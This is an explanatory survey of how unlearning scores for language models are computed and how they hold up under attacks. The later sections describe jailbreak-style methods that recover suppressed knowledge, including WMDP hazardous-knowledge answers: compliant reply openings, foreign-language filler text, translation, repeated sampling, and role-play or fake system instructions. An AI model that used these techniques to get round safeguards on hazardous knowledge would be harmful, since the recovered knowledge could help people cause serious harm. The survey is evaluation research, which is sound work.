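# How well unlearning scores for language models hold up under relearning, jailbreak prompts and other attacks

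## What is unlearning, and what do its scores compute?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though part of its training data had never been there. The idea is older than language models, but they have made it urgent. A large language model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from trillions of tokens, most of them gathered from the web, and it can later repeat some of that text. European data protection law gives people a right to demand deletion of their data, authors have sued over copyrighted books, and developers worry that a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon. Deleting a record from a database is simple because each record has its own row, but what a model learns from one document is spread over billions of numerical weights and mixed with what it learns from everything else.

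Unlearning aims to remove the influence of some training data, the *forget set*, while keeping the influence of other data, the *retain set*. The ideal method is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. This new model, the *retain model*, is the standard for comparison because it never trained on the forget set, so anything it gets right about that data comes from other sources or from guessing. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this method exact unlearning and describes it as too resource-intensive to be practical, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. It gives the example of two people who request deletion 31 days apart. The law allows 30 days for each request, so a single retraining run cannot serve both.

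Approximate methods train the finished model a little further, aiming for a model close to the one retraining would have produced. A stricter version of the goal, inspired by differential privacy, sets a numerical bound on how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU* that such a bound is hard to verify after the fact. In practice, researchers score the model on a benchmark.

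Maini and colleagues' TOFU benchmark consists of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors invented by GPT-4. A developer fine-tunes a model on all of them, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. No real text mentions these people, so the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

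MUSE uses real text, namely BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. The retain set for the novels is a fan wiki about them. MUSE covers six properties, three of which concern forgetting: the model should not copy the text, answer questions about it, or show statistical signs of having been trained on it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version of the paper has 3,668 questions, and another version has 4,157. The developer works on an off-the-shelf model, uses a corpus of related papers and code documents as the forget set, and never trains on the questions.

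The three benchmarks differ in whether a retain model exists. In TOFU it is easy to make, because the researcher only has to fine-tune the same base model on the remaining authors. MUSE could do the same by using base models that had not been exposed to the text. Llama-2 7B came out before the news articles, and ICLM-7B's pretraining data did not contain the Harry Potter books. WMDP has no retain model. Its hazardous knowledge came in during pretraining, from sources nobody has fully listed, and making a matching model without that knowledge would require another pretraining run. WMDP therefore uses random guessing as the comparison.

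### Unlearning methods

The crudest unlearning method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers a loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set. If $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the question $x$, gradient ascent lowers $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for every question-answer pair in the forget set. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the method never reaches a stopping point and keeps changing the weights long after the model has lost the answer.

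The gradient difference method, or GradDiff, adds a counterweight by training on the retain set in the ordinary way at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + \lambda\, L(\text{retain set}),$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The counterweight helps, though only up to a point. Maini and colleagues saw models begin to produce gibberish on all their test sets after as few as two passes over the forget set, even with methods that had access to retain data. One model, questioned about a fictitious writer's plans, trailed off into "running running running".

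*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a fix for this collapse. Its starting point is preference training, in which a developer gives the model a preferred and a dispreferred response to the same prompt. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each forget-set answer as a dispreferred response and supplies no preferred one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

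where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Write $r$ for the ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$. For a single answer the loss then equals $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, which cannot drop below zero. This lower bound is the reason that *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives for NPO's greater stability. The gradient makes the mechanism plainer. It is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, a factor that equals 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues used, the factor has roughly halved once the answer's probability is down by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. That sounds like a late brake, but over a fifty-token answer it amounts to a fall of about 18 per cent in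 the probability of each token.

A model trained with a bounded loss can still become unusable. On the MUSE news articles, plain NPO and gradient ascent both reduced the model's score on questions about the *retained* articles from 55.2 to 0. When NPO was combined with ordinary training on the retain set, the score was 40.5. SimNPO, a later variant, keeps the shape of the NPO loss but uses the answer's own probability, adjusted for its length, instead of a comparison with the original model.

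Another family of methods trains the model to give a replacement answer. The developer pairs each forget-set question with a reply such as "I do not know the answer" (Maini and colleagues wrote a hundred versions) and trains on those pairs together with the retain set. The loss does not refer to the true answer, so although the refusal becomes the most probable reply, the model may still assign the true answer a much higher probability than any false one.

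RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works inside the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a long vector of numbers, its activations. Li and colleagues choose one layer $\ell$ and a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, fixed for the whole of training, and pull the activations on hazardous text towards a multiple of that direction:

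$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $L_f$ is the length of the text, and $c$ is a constant that makes the target large. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text (Wikipedia articles) close to those of the original model. Training changes only layer $\ell$ and the two before it. Li and colleagues argue that the method works because later layers cannot process the inflated activations properly. On Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. *Disentangling Forgetting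 from Utility* (2026) still uses RMU as a baseline, comparing it with a new method by accuracy on WMDP.

All of these methods can lower a score, but they work in different ways, and a score detects some of those ways better than others.

### Scores that read generated text

The most direct test is to put a forget-set question to the model and compare its reply with the true answer. ROUGE-L does the comparison by finding the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. For a reply $f(x)$ and a true answer $y$,

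$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(f(x),\,y)}{|y|}.$$

TOFU uses this recall form. MUSE uses the F1 form, which also divides by the length of the reply and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. This keeps a long, rambling reply from scoring well by accident. Lee and colleagues compute it in two settings, VerbMem and KnowMem. VerbMem gives the model the opening tokens of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the original. KnowMem asks a question about the passage and compares the model's answer with the correct one. In all of these, the model writes its reply by greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, or by something close to it.

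Word overlap measures knowledge only loosely. TOFU contains the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that gave the same sentence with "Romance" as the genre would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, despite getting the only fact in question wrong. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework that brings the three benchmarks together, raises the same concern that a response can score well on ROUGE by matching the sentence template of TOFU's wordy answers.

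This is also why a retain model does not score zero. Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on the TOFU data before fine-tuning, when it had no information about the authors, and 0.98 afterward. On the MUSE news articles, the retain model scores 33.1 out of 100 on KnowMem and 20.8 on VerbMem, compared with 63.9 and 58.4 for the model trained on them. Gradient ascent and plain NPO produced unlearned models that score 0 on both, well below the retain model. Comparing them with the retain model would show that they have stopped answering sensibly.

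### Scores that read probabilities

An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can skip the reply. They feed the question and the correct answer in together and record how probable the model found each answer token, given the correct tokens before it. TOFU's probability score is

$$\text{Probability} = p_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

The exponent corrects for length, since each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Perplexity gives the same information on a different scale, where higher values mean less knowledge. It is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. When the loss is averaged over tokens, perplexity is one divided by the probability score, so a typical token probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) print the formula as $\exp\{-\log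 p(y\mid x)\}$, without the average. They also consider the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and the unlearned model's predictions, which measures how much the model's predictions have changed, not how little it now knows.

Maini and colleagues observed that probability and ROUGE can diverge in either direction. The true answer may lose most of its probability but remain the most likely reply, so greedy decoding still produces it and ROUGE stays high. Alternatively, a refusal may become more likely than the true answer, even though the true answer's probability barely changes. ROUGE then collapses although the model has not forgotten the answer.

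Raw probability has a weakness of its own. Fine-tuning teaches the exact wording of an answer as well as the fact, so a fall may mean only that the wording has gone. The Truth Ratio gets round this by comparing a paraphrase of the true answer with a false answer of similar form. If the model gives these two the probabilities $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$, Dorna and colleagues' definition comes to

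$$\text{Truth Ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}}+p_{\text{false}}}.$$

A Truth Ratio of 0.5 means the model gives the true and false answers equal probability, and values near 1 mean it gives the true answer a much higher probability. TOFU's original version divides the average length-normalised probability of five false answers by that of the true paraphrase, so knowledge makes it smaller. For the same pair of probabilities, if the original ratio is $R$, the newer one is $1/(1+R)$. With 0.6 on the true paraphrase and 0.2 on the false answer, for example, $R$ is one third and the Truth Ratio is 0.75. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't change when both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. Unlearning that made every sentence about an author a hundred times less probable would sharply lower the probability score but leave the Truth Ratio unchanged.

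To compute forget quality, TOFU's main score, the evaluator calculates the original Truth Ratio on every forget-set question for both the unlearned model and the retain model. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two distributions by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The score is the test's p-value, so a high score means the test did not detect a difference between the two models. When Maini and colleagues compared a retain model with one that had trained on the forget set, the p-value was about $2\times10^{-19}$. They test the Truth Ratio rather than raw probability because retain models trained from different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer, even though none of them has seen it. They prefer this test to a t-test because a t-test compares only averages and would miss other differences. None of their four baseline methods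 reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set, and on the larger ones the models that scored well had become unusable.

WMDP accuracy is also computed from the model's output-layer scores, without having the model generate text. The evaluator gives the model a question with four options, without marking the correct one, and takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D scores highest as the model's choice.

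### Exact Memorization and Extraction Strength

Two further scores sit between the groups just described. Exact Memorization (EM) feeds in the correct answer, as the probability score does, but keeps only whether the model's top-ranked token was right at each position:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathbf{1}\left\{\text{top-ranked token after } [x, y_{<k}] \text{ is } y_k\right\}.$$

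After a mistake the evaluator supplies the right token and carries on, so errors do not build up.

Extraction Strength (ES) starts from the question of how much of the answer someone would have to supply before the model completed the rest exactly. Wang and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues both print it as $1-\frac{1}{|y|}\min_k\{k \mid f([x,y^{<k}])=y^{>k}\}$. Read literally, this leaves a hole. The supplied part stops at token $k-1$ and the part to be completed begins at token $k+1$, so token $k$ belongs to neither. Letting $k$ be the number of answer tokens supplied closes it:

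$$\text{ES} = 1-\frac{1}{|y|}\,\min\left\{k \in \{0,\dots,|y|\} : f([x,y_{\le k}]) = y_{>k}\right\}.$$

A model that produces the whole answer without being given any of it has $k=0$ and an ES of 1. If no partial answer is enough for the model to produce the rest, $k$ equals the answer's full length and ES is 0.

Take an invented answer of ten tokens, one per word: "The poet Ilse Varga was born in Szeged in 1931." Suppose the model predicts every token correctly except the last, where it prefers 1930. EM is then 9/10 = 0.9. For ES, the model still gets the year wrong however many of the first nine tokens the evaluator supplies. The evaluator therefore has to supply all ten, so $k=10$ and ES is 0.

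Moving the single mistake changes ES but not EM. If the model errs only on the town, the eighth token, EM is still 0.9, but supplying eight tokens is enough and ES is 0.2. If it errs only on the first word, ES is 0.9. With greedy decoding, EM always depends on how many tokens the model gets wrong, and ES on where the last wrong one falls, so ES can never exceed EM for the same answer. ES also gives a low score to a model that knows the town and has only the year wrong, and a fact near the end of a sentence affects it much more than one near the beginning.

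The first-word case matters for unlearning by refusal. Suppose training has taught the model to open with "I do not know" and has changed nothing else. Its ROUGE score on the question will be close to zero. But once the evaluator supplies the word "The", the model can no longer open with the refusal, so it recites the rest of the answer, and EM and ES are both 0.9. This is the extreme case, because real refusal training probably alters more than the first token.

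### Membership inference and the retain-model correction

The remaining scores are based on signs that the model has seen a text before, rather than on the content of its answers. Membership inference uses the fact that models are usually more confident on text from their training data. The evaluator collects two groups of similar texts, the forget set and a holdout set that the model never trained on, and measures the model's confidence on each text. The simplest measure is the loss. Min-K% Prob, which Lee and colleagues use, averages over only the least probable tokens in a text, because those tend to show whether the text is unfamiliar. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is then the chance that a randomly chosen text from one group ranks above a randomly chosen text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means that the measure cannot separate the two groups.

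In practice the two groups are never perfectly matched, and even a model with no exposure to the forget set may rank one of them slightly higher. MUSE corrects for this with the retain model:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}})-\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}.$$

The ideal PrivLeak is zero. MUSE ranks texts in the opposite order from the one readers might expect, so a model that has just trained on the forget set has an AUC near 0 rather than near 1. An AUC of 0 is still perfect separation, with the order reversed. On the news articles, the retain model's AUC was 0.47, and the model before unlearning had a PrivLeak of −99.8 per cent. A large negative value means that the model still gives the forget set unusually high probabilities. A large positive value means over-unlearning, where the model gives the forget set lower probabilities than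 articles it was not trained on, which reveals that somebody tried to remove something.

The correction requires both a retain model and a well-matched holdout set, and a company handling a real deletion request is unlikely to have either. TOFU originally had no holdout set, so Dorna and colleagues had to make one by generating new fictional authors with the original prompts. Wang and colleagues left out every score that depends on a retain model.

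| Score | What the evaluator supplies | What the score reads | Sign of more remaining knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, KnowMem | The question | Generated reply | Higher |
| VerbMem | The opening of a passage | Generated continuation | Higher |
| ES | The question and the first $k$ answer tokens | Generated remainder | Higher |
| EM | The question and the correct answer | Top-ranked token at each position | Higher |
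| Probability | The question and the correct answer | Probability of the answer | Higher |
| Perplexity | The question and the correct answer | Inverse of that probability | Lower |
| Truth Ratio | The question with true and false answers | Their relative probability | Higher (lower in TOFU's original) |
| Forget quality | The same, for two models | Match between their Truth Ratios | Lower |
| PrivLeak | Forget-set and unseen texts | Confidence on each, relative to a retain model | More negative |
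| WMDP accuracy | A question with four options | Scores of the four letters | Higher; 25% is guessing |

Unlearning can appear to have worked, failed or gone too far on the same model, depending on which score is used. On the MUSE news articles, NPO combined with retain-set training lowered VerbMem to 1.2, far below the retain model's 20.8, so the model had practically stopped copying. Its KnowMem was 54.6, well above the retain model's 33.1 and not far from the 63.9 it had before unlearning, so it still answered many of the questions. Its PrivLeak was 105.8 per cent, which indicates strong over-unlearning.

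### Model robustness and metric robustness

All of these scores measure a model as the developer left it. They may change if an attacker changes the prompt, fine-tunes the model again or compresses its weights. Suppose ROUGE on the forget set drops to the retain model's level after unlearning, then climbs back when somebody rewords the questions. This could mean that the *model* was not robust, because the knowledge was recoverable, that the *metric* was not robust, because it measured forgetting by a behaviour that rewording could undo, or both. The first problem calls for a better unlearning method, and the second for a better score.

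Model robustness is how well an unlearned model resists recovery of the removed knowledge. To study it, a researcher chooses one score, attacks several unlearned models and uses the score to see which recover the least. Metric robustness is how well the score given to a model holds up after that model is attacked. To study this, the researcher compares several scores on a fixed set of models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate, since any single change could be due to the score or to the unlearning method. They therefore pool results over two language models, three forget-set sizes and four methods, so that the quirks of each method partly cancel out. Pooling helps only as far as the methods fail in different ways. If all four merely suppressed the answers, a score that fell with the suppression and rose with the attack would look unreliable however many models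 were pooled.

The two groups also set different standards for a robust score. Wang and colleagues allow scores to change under attack, as long as the scores before and after are roughly linearly related across models. Dorna and colleagues require that a verdict of successful unlearning survive harmless changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision. They also require that, when the model is retrained on the forget set, its score recover no faster than a retain model's would. Both groups recommend ES. Because a score that returned 0.3 for every model would be stable under any attack, Dorna and colleagues also test for faithfulness, which is how well a score separates models trained on the target knowledge from models that never had it.

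## How much do the scores change when only the prompt changes?

Changing the prompt is the mildest attack on an unlearned model. It usually requires no more access than an ordinary user has, and it leaves the model's weights, and therefore its knowledge, unchanged. If the score rises, either the original prompt failed to bring out something the model knew or, as is easy to overlook, the new prompt made a right answer easier to reach without that knowledge.

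### Why a new prompt can raise a score

Unlearning methods train on a limited set of texts and have the strongest effect on prompts that resemble those texts, which a reworded question may not. Researchers have turned questions into poems and dialogues, swapped technical terms for everyday words, and translated whole questions into other languages. If training taught the model to suppress an answer when certain words appear, a question without those words may still get the old answer.

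One method puts irrelevant filler text, in English or another language, before the unchanged question. Every token in a prompt influences the activations at later tokens, so even unrelated sentences can move the model away from the internal state in which training suppressed the answer. Another method puts several solved questions on other subjects before the real one. These show the model what form an answer should take, which matters a great deal on multiple-choice tests.

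A compliant opening is a few words placed at the start of the reply, saying that the answer follows. It bypasses a refusal that would have come there, as does the first answer token that an evaluator supplies for Extraction Strength.

Attackers can also use a program to search for the prompt. Some programs use the model's gradients to pick tokens that make a chosen answer more probable. This requires access to the weights but does not change them. Other programs use a second language model to write prompts, read the replies and try again. A long enough search for a known answer may produce that answer even from a model that never learned it.

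Repeated sampling replaces greedy decoding and can leave the prompt exactly as it was. If the true answer has probability $p$ on each random draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model gives an answer with probability $p=0.2$, the chance that the answer appears at least once in $n=5$ independent samples is about 0.67. Greedy decoding would never produce that answer if another reply is more probable.

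### The tenfold rise

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) is an early and still commonly cited test of rewording prompts. Dorna and colleagues cite it for the finding that simple paraphrasing can raise an unlearned model's scores tenfold. Doshi and Cooper Stickland applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ran LLMU as gradient ascent plus a term that keeps the model close to the original on harmless text. They scored the models on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and a set of general biology questions, and they report the most successful prompt change for each of the twelve combinations of method, model and question set.

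Accuracy rose more than tenfold in two of the twelve combinations, both with LLMU on Llama-3. Translating the questions into Hindi raised WMDP biology accuracy from 3.0 to 37.4 per cent, and translating them into Farsi raised cybersecurity accuracy from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent. In eight other combinations, accuracy rose by between 0 and 247 per cent, and adding five solved questions was the most effective change in six of those. With RMU on Llama-3, no prompt change recovered useful accuracy on either WMDP test.

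A model that only lacked the knowledge should score about 25 per cent by guessing, but the starting scores are 1 and 3 per cent. Doshi and Cooper Stickland gave no credit for a reply that was not one of the four letters, and they selected versions of each model that scored under 20 per cent. This selection favours models that have stopped answering in the expected form.

They also report accuracy on only the questions that a model answered with a letter. Dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions it answered. Translating the biology questions into Hindi made LLMU on Llama-3 answer far more often but somewhat less accurately. Before translation, it answered about 5 per cent of the questions and got 59.4 per cent of those right. Afterwards, it answered about 77 per cent and got 48.6 per cent of those right. Its cybersecurity score after translation, 17.8 per cent,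 is still worse than guessing.

### The answer written and the answer favoured

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) put the WMDP biology questions to models unlearned with eight methods and read each answer in two ways. The first accepts the model's output only if the next token is exactly A, B, C or D. The second ignores the output and takes whichever of the four letters has the highest score.

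For RMU on Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the unmodified questions was 14.3 per cent when measured from the model's written answers and 30.2 per cent when measured from the letter with the highest score. Only 36.9 per cent of the written answers were a letter, and 38.7 per cent of those were right. The 14.3 per cent figure counts everything else as wrong. On the questions where the model wrote something other than a letter, the highest-scoring letter was right 25.2 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. The malformed answers therefore pushed written accuracy below chance, but the letter scores recovered no knowledge from those questions. Jang and colleagues credit each malformed answer with the 25 per cent that a guess would earn, which brings written accuracy to 30.1 per cent, almost the same as the accuracy from letter scores.

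The same correction shrinks the tenfold rise. If every unanswered question gets a quarter of a mark, LLMU on Llama-3 rises from about 27 to 43 per cent in biology and from about 26 to 33 per cent in cybersecurity. These gains may be understated, because a model that favoured the right letter without writing it should get more than a quarter of a mark. RMU on Zephyr-7B allows a closer comparison, because both teams tested the version that Li and colleagues released. Doshi and Cooper Stickland's best prompt raised its biology accuracy from 14.6 to 27.4 per cent, a relative increase of 88 per cent, but with the correction the rise is from 30 to 33 per cent.

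Answer format cannot explain the effect of one of Jang and colleagues' attacks. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5 to about 30 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the model's answers were already letters. (One row of the results gives 18.3 per cent for the written answers, which does not fit the rest of that row.) Putting several paragraphs of meaningless Hindi before each question raised accuracy to 57.3 per cent by the written answer and 57.1 by the favoured letter. English and Latin filler each raised it to about 39 per cent. Translating the question itself into Hindi had no effect; accuracy by the written answer was 28.3 per cent. Jang and colleagues guess that the way the model splits Hindi text into tokens disrupts the suppression.

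They also compared all eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the favoured letter was right. The last column gives scores on tinyMMLU, a 100-question sample of MMLU, to show how much general ability remained after unlearning.

| Method | Plain question | Hindi filler | Best of ten prompt changes | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
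| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| TAR (tamper resistance) | 27.1 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| PB&J (PullBack & proJect) | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 61.2 |
| Representation Rerouting | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| Representation Noising | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 37.2 |
| GradDiff | 27.4 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 45.6 |

Apart from ELM, the largest gain is 3.9 points, and picking the best of ten results would produce some gain by luck alone. Representation Noising looks very stable, but its tinyMMLU score suggests that the model also lost much of its knowledge outside biology. Only the Hindi filler raised ELM's accuracy above 39 per cent, so an evaluator who had left it out would have seen only a modest weakness. The other methods could also have weaknesses that this test missed. RMU, for example, was stable under these ten prompt changes,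 but all of them used multiple-choice questions.

### Repeated sampling, repeated words and indirect questions

RMU did much worse on open questions in Qian, Zhang and colleagues' *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark with questions built from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. Qian and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen3, and tested the models with direct and indirect questions. If the model is supposed to forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, an indirect question asks on which continent he held citizenship. The question doesn't mention France, so the model has to supply that step itself.

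The benchmark has six kinds of indirect question, each based on a pattern of logical inference. Its forget quality is not the same as TOFU's. It is the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed,

$$\text{Forget quality} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of accuracy that unlearning removed depended heavily on how the question tested the fact. One method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting weight changes, removed 63.5 per cent of the accuracy on chained questions like the one about Louis Joseph, but only 27.6 per cent on questions that work backwards from a false consequence. After another method, attention shifting, the model became better at questions that apply a general rule to a particular case (a forget quality of −54.8 per cent).

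Qian and colleagues then attack only the questions on which unlearning appeared to work. If $S$ is that set, $T$ the attack and $f$ the unlearned model, the recovery rate is

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} V\big(f(T(x)),\,y\big),$$

where $V$ is 1 if another language model judges the reply to match the true answer $y$, and 0 otherwise. The sampling test draws five replies at a temperature of 0.8, a setting for how freely the model departs from its most probable words, and counts the fact as recovered if any of the five is right. The key-word test takes a single greedy reply after repeating the important words of the question. Its premise is that unlearning has only reduced the attention the model pays to those words.

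For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, sampling recovered 73.5 per cent of the answers to direct questions and repeated key words recovered 59.2 per cent. The corresponding rates were 42.4 and 51.9 per cent for gradient ascent, and 49.2 and 30.9 per cent for NPO. RMU's rates were lower on the smaller Qwen3 model, at 32.1 and 35.5 per cent. Across all the models and methods, sampling recovered between 4 and 96 per cent of the answers to direct questions. Recovery rates were higher for indirect than for direct questions in 14 of the 18 combinations with sampling and in 12 with repeated key words.

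The sampling figures need a correction for lucky guesses, which the benchmark does not make. A model that knew nothing about Louis Joseph and picked at random among six continents would name the right one at least once in five tries with probability $1-(5/6)^5$, or 60 per cent. Guessing may explain some of the difference between direct and indirect questions, as indirect ones can have fewer plausible answers. Because the models learned these facts in pretraining, there is no retain model to show how often a model that never learned them would pass. The key-word test allows only one reply, so its 59.2 per cent for RMU is harder to attribute to luck.

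The recovery rate is also measured against what each method removed, which varies. Attention shifting removed only 5.8 per cent of Llama's accuracy on direct questions, so its sampling recovery rate of 78.1 per cent covers only a small set of questions, which the model was probably already close to answering. A method called PALU had a rate of just 4.0 per cent on the same model, but it also halved the model's performance on a general reasoning test, and a damaged model recovers few facts under any prompt.

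### Eight kinds of attack on TOFU

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared TOFU's standard score with the results of attacks on the same questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 fictitious authors, then had it forget two of them, who account for 40 questions. The unlearning methods were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which trains the model towards plausible alternative answers. A second language model then wrote prompts in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority and fake system instructions, and revised the ones that failed. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed. Any rating above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

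| Method | Forget quality | Direct request (%) | Fake system instruction (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Completion (%) | Average of all eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5 | 87.5 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 50.0 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

Gupta and colleagues' "unprotected base model", presumably the fine-tuned model before unlearning, averaged 87.5 per cent. Three in four attacks on SimNPO succeeded, even though the standard score barely distinguished it from a retain model.

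Elaborate prompting probably explains little of that gap. The direct requests, which only told the model to answer from its training data and to give the full answer, succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. The more elaborate styles raised that rate by at most 12.5 points and often lowered it. More of the gap comes from the difference in what the two scores measure. TOFU's forget quality is based on Truth Ratios, not on the model's replies. With 40 questions per model, its test finds a difference at the 5 per cent level only if the two cumulative curves are about 0.30 apart at some point, so a model can pass and still produce many of the old answers.

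The attack rate is also a loose measure, and its 0.2 threshold for counting a reply as a leak is low. The rating model gave 0.739 to a reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE-L, so they may also be inflated when a reply matches TOFU's sentence templates. A human annotator checked ten replies, chosen to cover a range of cases, and agreed with the leak-or-safe label on seven. Two of the seven replies counted as leaks contained no correct information, and one reply counted as safe contained the answer.

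Gupta and colleagues do not report results for the same attacks on a retain model, which would show how many of the attacks can succeed without any knowledge of the forgotten authors. Their main example is a SimNPO model that, under an appeal to authority, correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that had never encountered him could guess that from his surname. Other replies are much stronger evidence. For example, the AltPO model reproduced, word for word, the reference sentence about the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won. So some of the forgotten text was certainly still in the models, though the attack success rate of 73 to 84 per cent does not measure how much.

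Plain translation, which had been very effective against LLMU, appeared to do almost nothing here. Gupta and colleagues put the 40 questions to the four models in seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95 per cent) had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. But ROUGE-L measures word overlap, which makes it a doubtful measure here. If a model replied in Arabic and the reference answer was in English, even a perfect answer would share almost no words with it. No reply to the questions in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese scored above 0.3 with any of the four methods, which fits this explanation.

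Rewording the prompts can raise every model's score without changing how the methods compare. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method, ranks methods on TOFU after paraphrasing and altering the questions, and finds the ranking consistent with the one from standard scores. The rankings agree partly because the combined score used includes the model's general usefulness, which does not depend on the reworded questions.

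### Attack or better question?

If a changed prompt reveals more knowledge than the plain question, an evaluator could score the model on the changed prompt instead. Dorna and colleagues do this with a score called Jailbreak ROUGE. The evaluator asks a forget-set question, adds a compliant opening, and computes ROUGE between the reply and the true answer. A model that has only learned to begin with a refusal should score low on ordinary ROUGE and high on Jailbreak ROUGE.

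In Dorna and colleagues' test of faithfulness, Jailbreak ROUGE ranked a model trained on the forget set above one that was not with probability 0.83, compared with 0.79 for ordinary ROUGE and 0.89 for ROUGE with paraphrases. Jailbreak ROUGE's small advantage over ordinary ROUGE is unsurprising, because none of the models in that test had been through unlearning, so they had no trained refusals for the jailbreak opening to get past. The test therefore left out the case where Jailbreak ROUGE should be most useful. When they also took account of changes to the weights, Jailbreak ROUGE scored 0.69 overall and ordinary ROUGE 0.70.

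Wang and colleagues treat the same kind of prompt as an attack on the metric. Dorna and colleagues disagree. They argue that relearning and quantization suit a final audit because they need access to the weights and extra computation, while a new prompt takes almost no extra work and can be part of every evaluation. They add that Wang and colleagues found jailbreak prompts among the less effective interventions. Dorna and colleagues' own evaluation already replaces TOFU's questions with paraphrases, because the model trained on the originals.

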